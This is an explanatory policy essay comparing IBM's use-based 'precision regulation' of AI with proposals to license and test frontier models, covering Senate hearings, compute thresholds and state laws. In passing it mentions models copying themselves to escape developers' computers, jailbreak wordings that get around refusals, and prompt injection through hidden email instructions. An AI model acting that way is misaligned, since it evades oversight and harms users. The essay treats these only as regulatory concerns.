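# Regulating AI uses or regulating powerful models: IBM's precision regulation and the frontier-model proposals

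## The 2023 Senate hearing and IBM's case for regulating uses

Lawmakers who want to regulate artificial intelligence have to decide what the rules apply to. Under use-based regulation, a company's duties depend on what it uses an AI system for. A bank that uses software to rank loan applicants, for example, takes on obligations that a restaurant with a booking chatbot does not. Under model-based regulation, duties depend on properties of the model, such as what it can do or how much computing power was used to train it, regardless of how anyone later uses it. A law can combine the two, but the emphasis determines which companies bear the burden and when the state intervenes.

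A US Senate subcommittee heard arguments for both approaches at a public hearing on 16 May 2023. IBM argued for what it calls precision regulation, which would govern the deployment of AI in specific uses, with stricter rules for riskier uses, but would not regulate the technology itself.

### The hearing

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of a clone of his voice, made by software trained on his floor speeches. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written the words. He called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI" and said Congress had failed to act in time on social media.

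Three witnesses testified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested testing and licensing for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods, thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate uses of AI.

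The witnesses also agreed on several points. Altman and Marcus both welcomed Blumenthal's idea of "nutrition labels" for models, and Montgomery described a similar fact sheet that IBM already produced. Altman and Montgomery both wanted people to know when they are dealing with a machine. Nobody argued for leaving AI unregulated. This surprised Richard Durbin, the chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, who could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When he asked IBM to explain the change, Montgomery replied that the company had not changed and had called for precision regulation for years. She added that the law should apply "at the point of risk", which is "the point at which technology meets society".

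The choice had become pressing because companies had changed how they build AI. Most older systems did one job, such as detecting fraud. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build many products on it. One example is GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time of the hearing. IBM prefers the term "foundation model", and in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, Montgomery and two colleagues compare such a model to a person who has spent so long learning to cook that they can make almost any dish easily. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

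The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use; one company can be both. If a system has only one use, a rule about the model is nearly the same as a rule about its use. A general-purpose model has many uses, so the two kinds of rule differ. Its developer may supply thousands of banks, hospitals and schools without knowing how each will use it. Use-based proposals address this by naming high-risk uses, which the law subjects to stricter duties because they can seriously harm people. Lending, hiring and policing are the usual examples.

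### The scheme of 2020

IBM set out its position in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who directed the company's Policy Lab from Washington and Brussels. The paper proposes three principles. Accountability should be proportionate to the application's risk and the organisation's role. Companies should be transparent about where they deploy AI, how they use it and why it reaches a given determination. For fairness and security, they should test AI for bias before deployment and, where appropriate, during use.

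Hagemann and Leclerc distinguish "providers", which contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, from "owners", which train, manage, control, operate or own the models that go into commercial use. This is close to the distinction between developers and deployers, except that a company that trains a model seems to count as an owner. The wording suits a market in which the firm that trains a model also runs it, or at least knows what it is for.

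Every provider and owner would carry out an initial risk assessment, which would determine how heavy their duties are. The assessment would consider the system's intended use, its end-user, its level of automation (and so how far a human takes part), and how much the end-user relies on it. A low-risk system would need only a cursory appraisal, while a high-risk one would need a detailed assessment that the company documents, keeps for a minimum period and opens to audit.

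That assessment is one of five duties. A company would also appoint a lead AI ethics official responsible for internal guidance and compliance. It would disclose the purpose of its AI systems to consumers and businesses, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets. If a system's output has significant implications for individuals, the company would have to be able to explain how and why the system reached its conclusion. It would keep audit trails of input and training data for this purpose. It would also test its systems for bias, robustness and security before and after sale or deployment, and correct any problems it found.

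Little of this requires a new statute. Hagemann and Leclerc argue that common definitions, best practices and global standards can produce good testing without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Governments would bring interested parties together through bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, help pay for testbeds, and give firms that certify to recognised standards some protection from liability. Anti-discrimination law would still apply to automated decisions as it does to human ones. The 2020 scheme is softer than the word "regulation" implies, because companies judge their own risk first and much of the remaining oversight comes from standards that industry helps write.

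### What Montgomery asked Congress to do

By the time of the hearing, IBM was asking for more. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, a tool that can help to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and argued that the rules for those products are not based primarily on the wrench. She drew four elements for a law from this analogy.

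The strictest rules should apply to the riskiest uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants should not face the same rules as a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. Clear guidance should identify which uses are inherently high-risk, based partly on the size and likelihood of the possible harm. Consumers should know when they are interacting with AI and whether they can turn to a real person. For higher-risk uses, the law should require companies to carry out impact assessments that show how their systems perform on tests for bias and how else they could affect the public, and to attest that they have done so.

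The second and fourth elements go beyond the 2020 paper. With a common list of high-risk uses, companies no longer decide entirely for themselves which uses are high-risk, and a legal requirement to assess and attest is firmer than a standard that a company adopts to gain a liability shield.

Montgomery then addressed those who, because of generative AI, wanted to regulate AI "in a vacuum, rather than its application". She warned that this would be "a serious error" that would arbitrarily hinder innovation. She also argued that rules about uses still apply when the technology changes. A ban on discriminatory lending binds a bank whether its scores come from a spreadsheet, a statistical model or a language model, whereas a rule written around a technical feature needs rewriting once that feature stops mattering. This is probably the strongest point in the testimony. It applies to any harm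 that lawmakers can tie to a recognisable use, and the dispute with Altman's side is largely about whether all the serious harms can be tied to one.

She also opposed the six-month pause in AI development that some prominent figures had called for that spring. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that she questioned "how practical it is to pause".

Montgomery gave more detail three weeks later, on 5 June, in written answers to senators' questions. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023) states the principle behind precision regulation more specifically, saying that rules should address specific harms and fall on the organisations "best equipped to remediate problems". She asked for a way to identify direct harms to consumers that no existing regulator has the power to remedy. She also asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on the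 same matter. She wanted agencies with technical expertise to enforce the new rules, and individuals to have no private right to sue under them.

Montgomery disagreed with Altman about liability. He had told the senators that a very new technology needed a new framework, while she thought existing common law would work through most of the questions. She also thought that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, should not extend to AI. Her answers would have left enforcement almost entirely to federal agencies. State laws would be overridden and people could not sue under the new laws, so if an agency lacked the staff or will to act, a person harmed by an AI system would have only the remedies in older law.

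IBM's scheme is not entirely use-based, however. When discussing transparency, Montgomery also asked that the law require developers to disclose technical information about how a model was developed and how it performs, "as well as the data used to train it". Nothing in that sentence limits the duty to high-risk uses. It applies to anyone who develops a model, and it requires more of developers than Hagemann and Leclerc's proposal, which centred on disclosing a system's purpose. IBM and Altman therefore disagreed less in May 2023 than the wrench suggests. Both accepted some duties on developers, but they differed over whether a developer should need the state's permission.

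### A lender's credit model, step by step

Montgomery named credit applications and law enforcement investigations as uses that raise particularly high concern. Suppose a software vendor builds a model to score applicants for personal loans, and a bank buys it. Under the 2020 paper and the 2023 proposals combined, the model would go through roughly these steps.

1. The vendor and the bank each appoint an official who answers for trustworthy AI.
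2. Each makes an initial risk assessment. The intended use is deciding who gets a loan, and the end-user is a loan officer. If the officer sees little besides the score and nearly always follows it, automation and reliance are both high. If the score is one item in a file that the officer reads in full, they are lower. Official guidance that lists credit as inherently high-risk would probably settle the classification either way.
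3. Because the use is high-risk, a detailed and auditable impact assessment follows. It reports how the model performs against tests for bias, and the company attests that it has carried out the work.
4. The vendor discloses technical information about the model and the data that went into training it. IBM's own format for this is the AI Factsheet.
5. Vendor and bank test the system before launch. If it turns down applicants from one group far more often than others with similar repayment records, they have to correct it. The bank also answers for compliance with the laws on discrimination and financial disclosure.
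6. The bank tells applicants that an AI system is involved and whether they can speak to a person. An applicant whom it refuses can learn how and why the system reached its conclusion, in terms that a layperson can follow.
7. After launch the bank keeps monitoring the model and tests it again.
8. Agencies with the relevant expertise enforce all this. The applicant cannot sue under the new AI rules, though older anti-discrimination law still applies to the loan.

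Hagemann, Leclerc and Montgomery do not specify how large a disparity would count as a failure in step 5, although the answer determines how much protection the applicant gets. The bank does not need approval before launch, because the scheme relies on records, tests and later enforcement.

The example gets harder if the vendor has built its product on another company's general-purpose model. That company would have to make the disclosure in step 4, and the principle of placing duties on whoever can best fix a problem might also apply to it if the bias came from its training data. But the risk assessment in step 2 starts from an intended use, and the developer of a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Writing on foundation models, Montgomery and her colleagues still asked that policy be "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems" and that governments carefully study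 emerging risks.

### From "not an AI licensing regime" to quick reviews

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive, soon condensed the company's position into three tenets: regulate AI risk, not algorithms; make creators and deployers of AI accountable, not immune to liability; and support open innovation, "not an AI licensing regime". He argued that licensing would raise costs, put smaller firms and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and risk a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense.

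Krishna used semiconductors as his example instead of a wrench. He wrote that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates "when, where, and how those products are used". The comparison supports his point about invention but gives less support to his wider case for regulating uses. Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China based on the chips' technical performance, and these controls apply before anyone has used the chips.

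The tenet on liability can be reconciled with the safe harbours that Hagemann and Leclerc had proposed. Krishna rejected a broad shield that would apply "irrespective of reasonable care", and a safe harbour for firms that certify to a standard is a way of defining reasonable care.

By 2025 many states were writing their own AI laws, and the argument in Washington had shifted to the states. Senator Ted Cruz had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. In October Krishna regretted the result. "I'm actually sorry", he said in Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, explaining that IBM had long wanted federal legislation.

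Montgomery's list had also included preemption, but with federal duties to replace the state ones, and a moratorium alone creates no such duties. When the reporters asked which AI rules the federal government should impose, Krishna pointed to existing laws, including those on mail fraud and consumer financial protection. The published interview does not mention the impact assessments that IBM had urged on Congress two years earlier, but it was condensed, so the omission may not mean much.

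In May 2026 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made a concession in the other direction by accepting a model-based check, provided it was fast. Federal officials were by then examining AI models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Such a review looks at what a model can do, before anyone knows its uses. According to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna thought these reviews would serve everybody well if the government reached its judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but would harm the country's position if they grew into a "bloated bureaucracy". In the same interview he repeated the older position, praising banking regulators for regulating the use case and not treating AI as a different technology.

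The federal government formalized such checks a month later, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) places its requirements on federal agencies. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination.

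Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still under development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is the simplest form of the use-based approach, since it applies existing criminal law to a harmful act.

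The trigger for early access is a property of the model, as Altman had proposed in 2023, but developers are under no obligation. IBM could support this without giving up its slogan, and it did so the same day. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) praised the order as a measure on AI and cybersecurity and emphasized the need to secure AI and open-source software. He did not mention the benchmarking or the early access to models, so the statement is weak evidence that IBM now supports model-based oversight more broadly. He backed the order again a day later, according to Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026).

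IBM's executives have maintained the same position in the autumn of 2026, amid much louder public alarm about AI. Business Standard's *Vigilance, not pause, answer to AI risks* (2026) reports that in October Sandip Patel, who runs the company in India and South Asia, argued that no technology needs to be "artificially paused" and that the task is to build the right governance and usage around it. Patel did acknowledge that the risks of autonomous AI agents are real, and he included rogue agents among them. Unlike unfair scoring in lending, that danger is not tied to a particular use.

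According to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), Krishna, IBM's chief executive, spoke in New Delhi on 16 November, where he credited the Indian government for its restraint and called Europe "the only place where they regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard". He did not name a law, but the obvious candidate is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act largely regulates AI by use, much as IBM recommended in 2020. It attaches duties of assessment, documentation and human oversight to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. If he meant that law, his objection can hardly be only that Europe regulates the wrong thing, and he may also think the Act requires too much of companies.

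## The case for licensing and testing the most capable models

IBM would let a company release a model without permission and would regulate how people use it. Altman and Marcus wanted outsiders to examine the most powerful systems before release. Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley made licensing the first item in a legislative framework. A licence, in the strict sense, is an authority's permission, without which an activity may not go ahead. The three proposals for outside examination differ in what would trigger it and what a developer would have to show.

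### Altman's licence

Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities in his written testimony to the Senate (reproduced with a transcript of the hearing in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above that threshold and could revoke the licence. The agency would also apply safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

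Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall. Altman replied that the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a threshold that could move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred to draw the line by capability, which he thought harder but more accurate. His examples were a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents. The second example is fairly specific, but the first would need a numerical threshold, because almost any fluent chatbot can persuade some people.

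Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that his proposed licence was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that 2023's models did not need it. He said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, leaving room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. He conceded that a smaller model can still cause great harm.

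### Marcus's safety review

Marcus modeled his proposal on drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Before a wide release, a developer would make a safety case arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would check it. The need for review would depend on how many people the release reached. He could accept a release to a million or ten million people without one, but not to a hundred million.

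That makes his proposal only partly model-based. A mediocre model in a very popular app would need a review, while a highly capable model with few users might not. The rule suits the harms that worried him most, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, because they grow with the number of users. It suits weapons and hacking less well, because a single malicious user may be enough to cause the harm.

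Marcus proposed a "nimble monitoring agency" that would watch products after release and could order recalls. He gave the example of AutoGPT, which outside programmers built within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT. The software let a model use the internet and write code with little supervision. Marcus wanted an external agency to ask about cybersecurity before such a product came out. The example supports monitoring after release at least as strongly as review before it, because a review of GPT-4 alone before its release could not have covered AutoGPT, which did not yet exist.

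He also wanted public money for research on trustworthy AI, and an international agency, partly because companies might have to train a separate, expensive model for each country if every country wrote its own rules. Altman agreed, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and America's influence over the supply of chips as leverage. Neither explained how such a body would get authority over China.

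### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington. The text, which a database of AI policy documents holds as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), has five parts:

1. An independent oversight body would run a licensing regime. To hold a licence, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of incidents. The body could audit applicants.
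2. Companies would be liable for harms, both to the oversight body and to individuals, who could sue. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI.
3. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.
4. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would mark deepfakes.
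5. Companies that deploy AI in high-risk situations would have to tell people about it and offer a human review of decisions. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The first part covers developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and developers of models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The framework is therefore a hybrid, since the licence requirement can depend on either the model itself or its use. If credit counted as a high-risk situation, the vendor of the loan-scoring model described earlier would need a licence, whereas under IBM's scheme it needs only to assess, disclose and test. The senators also went further than Altman by naming GPT-4, because he had exempted the models of the day.

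The framework does not define "sophisticated", and it uses registering and licensing interchangeably, although a government can refuse a licence, whereas registration only lets it know who is building what. The framework's second part reflects the views Hawley expressed at the hearing, where he doubted that any agency would escape the influence of the companies it regulated and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue.

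### Why examine a model before it has a use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published between the hearing and the framework, is the fullest statement of the theory behind these proposals. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argues that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. It gives three reasons for acting earlier.

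Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and no developer can test every task in advance. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but their argument rests only partly on them, because capabilities also change after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and customers can retrain a model on their own data or connect it to a search engine.

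The second difficulty is that safeguards are unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also get an AI assistant to follow instructions hidden in an email. Developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the difference depends on what the user intends to do with the answer.

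Finally, models and their capabilities spread beyond the original developer. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Within a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted its parameters online against the company's terms. Rivals also catch up. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Someone may also steal a model before its developer releases it.

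Together, the three points imply that regulators need to act before a model is released, and perhaps while it is being trained. If nobody knows what a model can do, legislators cannot list its dangerous uses beforehand. If its safeguards fail, rules that bind banks and hospitals will not stop a criminal from misusing it. Once copies are circulating, regulators cannot recall them.

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks. First, experts from government, industry and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. The standards would include a risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, a release decision based on the assessed risk, and monitoring afterwards. Second, regulators would see what developers are doing through registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to get companies to comply, with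 options ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licences.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" is more cautious about licences than the Senate hearing might suggest. In its view, licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate. Licensing could have been excessive for the models of 2023. A licence to deploy a model would resemble drug approval. Licences for development are rarer, but the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The case for licensing development is that a model can do damage before its official release if it is stolen or used internally.

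### Measuring a model by its training compute

A rule about powerful models has to identify them before anyone has tested them. The usual device is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the rule. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

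Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

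6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. California's frontier law sets its threshold at 10^26. The model in the example exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. To exceed California's with the same number of parameters, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

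Compute has practical advantages as a trigger because it is known before training starts and requires chips and money that a regulator can trace. Caputo (2025) adds that "scaling laws", which link a model's inputs to its performance, let officials predict roughly what a bigger training run will produce.

The main objection is that this link is weakening. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research marks 10^26 FLOP as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, chose the figure as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Any such proxy becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gains in efficiency at around 400% a year. If a developer could match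 the example model a year later with a quarter of the computation, the new model would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below the European threshold despite being equally capable.

A threshold based on training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

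Which computation should count toward a model's total is also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that post-training, the refinement that follows a model's first long training run, takes 10 to 20% of the total. If the first run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model falls below the 10^26 threshold on that run alone, but if post-training makes up a fifth of the total, the full figure is about 1.1 × 10^26. California's statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which puts this model over the threshold. How to treat failed runs, or the computation used to produce synthetic training data, is less clear. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated computations and discarded branches, because developers could otherwise leave large parts of their work out of the total.

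Defenders of model-based regulation have two replies. One is to let a regulator adjust the threshold, as Altman suggested. That helps when a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover ordinary models, but not when training compute is the wrong thing to measure. The other is to test capabilities directly, as in Executive Order 14409, whose threshold depends on a model's cyber capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a purpose of regulation is to gather that evidence. This objection is weaker where a good test exists. A regulator could also use compute to decide which models to test, and the results to decide what duties follow.

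Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. The rules would apply to developers based on something like their annual spending on AI research. They would cover all of a developer's relevant activities, including models it uses only internally, the protection of its algorithmic secrets and its defences against sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such firms in the United States. Companies are also more stable targets for regulation than models, which Ball notes may change almost weekly.

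This trigger would not cover a small firm that makes a cheap breakthrough, or anyone who runs a copied model. Ball himself expects a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so company-based regulation may be better at giving society early warning than at containing a danger permanently. California's law combines the approaches by using a compute threshold to define which models count and placing the heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

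### The dispute over a new agency

Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence from a commission, and asked each witness whether AI needed its own agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she did not think so, but when Graham asked about licences for these tools, she answered "some of them potentially, yes". IBM's later slogan against licensing omits that qualification.

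She set out her objections a week later in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She argued that existing agencies know their fields, and that a new AI agency would not understand railways, for example, as the Federal Railroad Administration does. Setting one up would also, in her view, take years, add red tape and further complicate overlaps in authority. She wanted Congress instead to make "every agency an AI agency", with money for expertise and a central advisory office that would not regulate.

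This argument is persuasive for AI in trains, cars and loans, but it doesn't cover the case that concerned Altman. A general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to use falls under no agency's jurisdiction, and Montgomery's advisory office would have no power over it. In June 2023, the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

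The more serious doubts are about whether such an agency would work. Blumenthal, who supported one, warned at the hearing that companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Ball argues that a central regulator would also give doctors, lawyers, media companies and others threatened by AI a single place to lobby for limits on it. He prefers competing private bodies authorised by the government. Developers could choose to join one in return for protection from some lawsuits.

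According to a 2026 Lawfare article, the executive branch is considering a version of that idea, a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would legally bind its members, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The libertarian Cato Institute points to FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers in this way. Such an organisation could employ people who understand the technology, but its rules would determine whether it could refuse a model's release.

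### What became of the licence

In the absence of a federal statute, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report presents mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents. New York gives them 72 hours to report, while California's deadlines vary with the severity of the incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

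None of the three laws requires a licence. A developer that has published its framework and made its disclosures may release its model. Of the three building blocks that Anderljung and colleagues propose, the states have adopted the second, visibility, and much less of the other two. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI adds that the top three developers have all recently weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), even these laws face pressure from the federal administration, which issued an order in December 2025 that seeks to override state AI regulation.

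In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above 10^26 FLOP and forbid developers to deploy such a model unless they take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. This is close to a licence, but developers could release a model without passing the tests as long as they took part and handed over the required materials. The bill also drops high-risk uses as a trigger, which the senators' 2023 proposal had included.

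Other federal proposals have focused on release. A Senate draft would give the government power to block models, and opponents stopped a bill for 45-day access before release. In October 2026 Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A power to block is weaker than a licence, even where the grounds are broad, because release stays lawful until officials act. Officials must therefore gather the evidence and meet the deadlines, whereas an applicant for a licence has to make its case first.

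ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", even though the June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. If that is accurate, American developers already need something like permission to release frontier models, without the published standards and independent audits that Altman asked for in 2023.

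## Which risks each approach catches and misses

Both approaches leave gaps. A job applicant rejected by a crude scoring program gets no protection from frontier-model licensing, and rules for employers don't stop hackers. Much of the dispute is about how serious such gaps are and how far other laws fill them. In the five cases that follow, which make this easier to judge, use-based regulation means something like IBM's 2023 scheme, and model-based regulation means safety tests and a licence for models above a threshold.

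### A biased hiring tool built on a small model

A software vendor trains a small language model to rank job applications, using an employer's decisions from the past ten years. The employer mostly hired men, so the model learns to prefer applications that resemble those men's. The model has 100 million parameters and is trained on 2 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one eight-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

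| | Use-based regulation | Model-based regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Vendor and employer | Nobody |
| Check before launch | Bias tests and an impact assessment | None |
| Gap | Tools that fall outside the list of high-risk uses | The whole case |

A lower threshold would not make the model-based approach work here. The harm comes from the old records and from how the employer uses the score, and a simple statistical formula fitted to the same records could do as much damage. A threshold low enough to cover this tool would also cover a great deal of ordinary software. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework could cover the tool, but only because it also applies to AI used in high-risk situations.

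Regulating AI by use requires a list of high-risk uses, which is hard to draw up. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classed AI in employment as high-risk. IBM (2021) told the Commission that being used in this area does not by itself make a system high-risk, and asked for human-resources software to be classified use by use. That is sensible for a program that books interview rooms, but IBM did not name the tools it would exempt, and any exemption gives vendors a reason to describe a tool that ranks candidates as mere support for the recruiter.

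### A hospital assistant built on a frontier model

A hospital buys an assistant that summarises patients' records and suggests drug doses. The vendor built it on another company's frontier model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles in such a chain: the model's provider, those who fine-tune it, those who integrate it into a product, and the deployer.

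| | Use-based regulation | Model-based regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Vendor and hospital | Developer of the frontier model |
| What they test | Advice to doctors on real wards | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons |
| Gap | Faults in the model that the hospital cannot repair | Errors that arise from local records and routines |

IBM's side argues, with good reason, that harm depends on context. A test of the model cannot reveal that a hospital's records often omit allergies, or that its night-shift doctors accept every suggestion. The same model may be safe on a ward where a pharmacist checks each dose and dangerous on one where nobody does. Even a country that licensed frontier models would need rules for how hospitals use them.

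Now suppose that the model confuses two drugs with similar names for every customer. Once the hospital notices, it can warn its staff or block certain answers. Only the developer can retrain the model, which would fix the fault for all customers at once. The developer should therefore bear the duty under IBM's own principle that duties belong with whoever is best equipped to fix a problem. Yet in the written answers that state this principle, Montgomery also wanted rules for protecting children aimed at organisations "actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals". Both tests make the hospital responsible if it trains its own model, but they can make different companies responsible if it buys access to someone else's.

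IBM had recognized this difficulty two years earlier, in a 2021 submission that described a market in which roles shift and accepted that sometimes the original developer and sometimes a later user should test for bias and accuracy. But IBM also proposed an amendment under which suppliers of pre-trained models, among others, "should not be considered providers" under the Act. The draft Act expected such suppliers to cooperate with customers who had to comply. Cooperation can get the hospital documents and test results, but it does not oblige the developer to retrain the model, and a small clinic has little bargaining power to demand retraining by contract.

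The principle is sound, but it does not support a law that concentrates on deployers. Who can best fix a fault depends on where it lies, and usually nobody knows that until someone investigates. A law that assigns duties in advance therefore has to give some to both the developer and the deployer.

### A capability that nobody had listed

The hospital would have no reason to test whether the model behind its assistant can break encryption. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had made progress on a related task, attacking a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic, and HAWK's designers built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026),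 the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

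A legislator listing high-risk uses would think of lending, hiring and medicine, but probably not of research on lattices, the mathematical structures that HAWK is based on. Anderljung and colleagues predicted this gap in 2023. Model-based rules do not automatically close it, because a regulator with a fixed list of tests could also have missed the capability. Anthropic writes that models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, and researchers at Anthropic and three universities have only now built a benchmark for such work.

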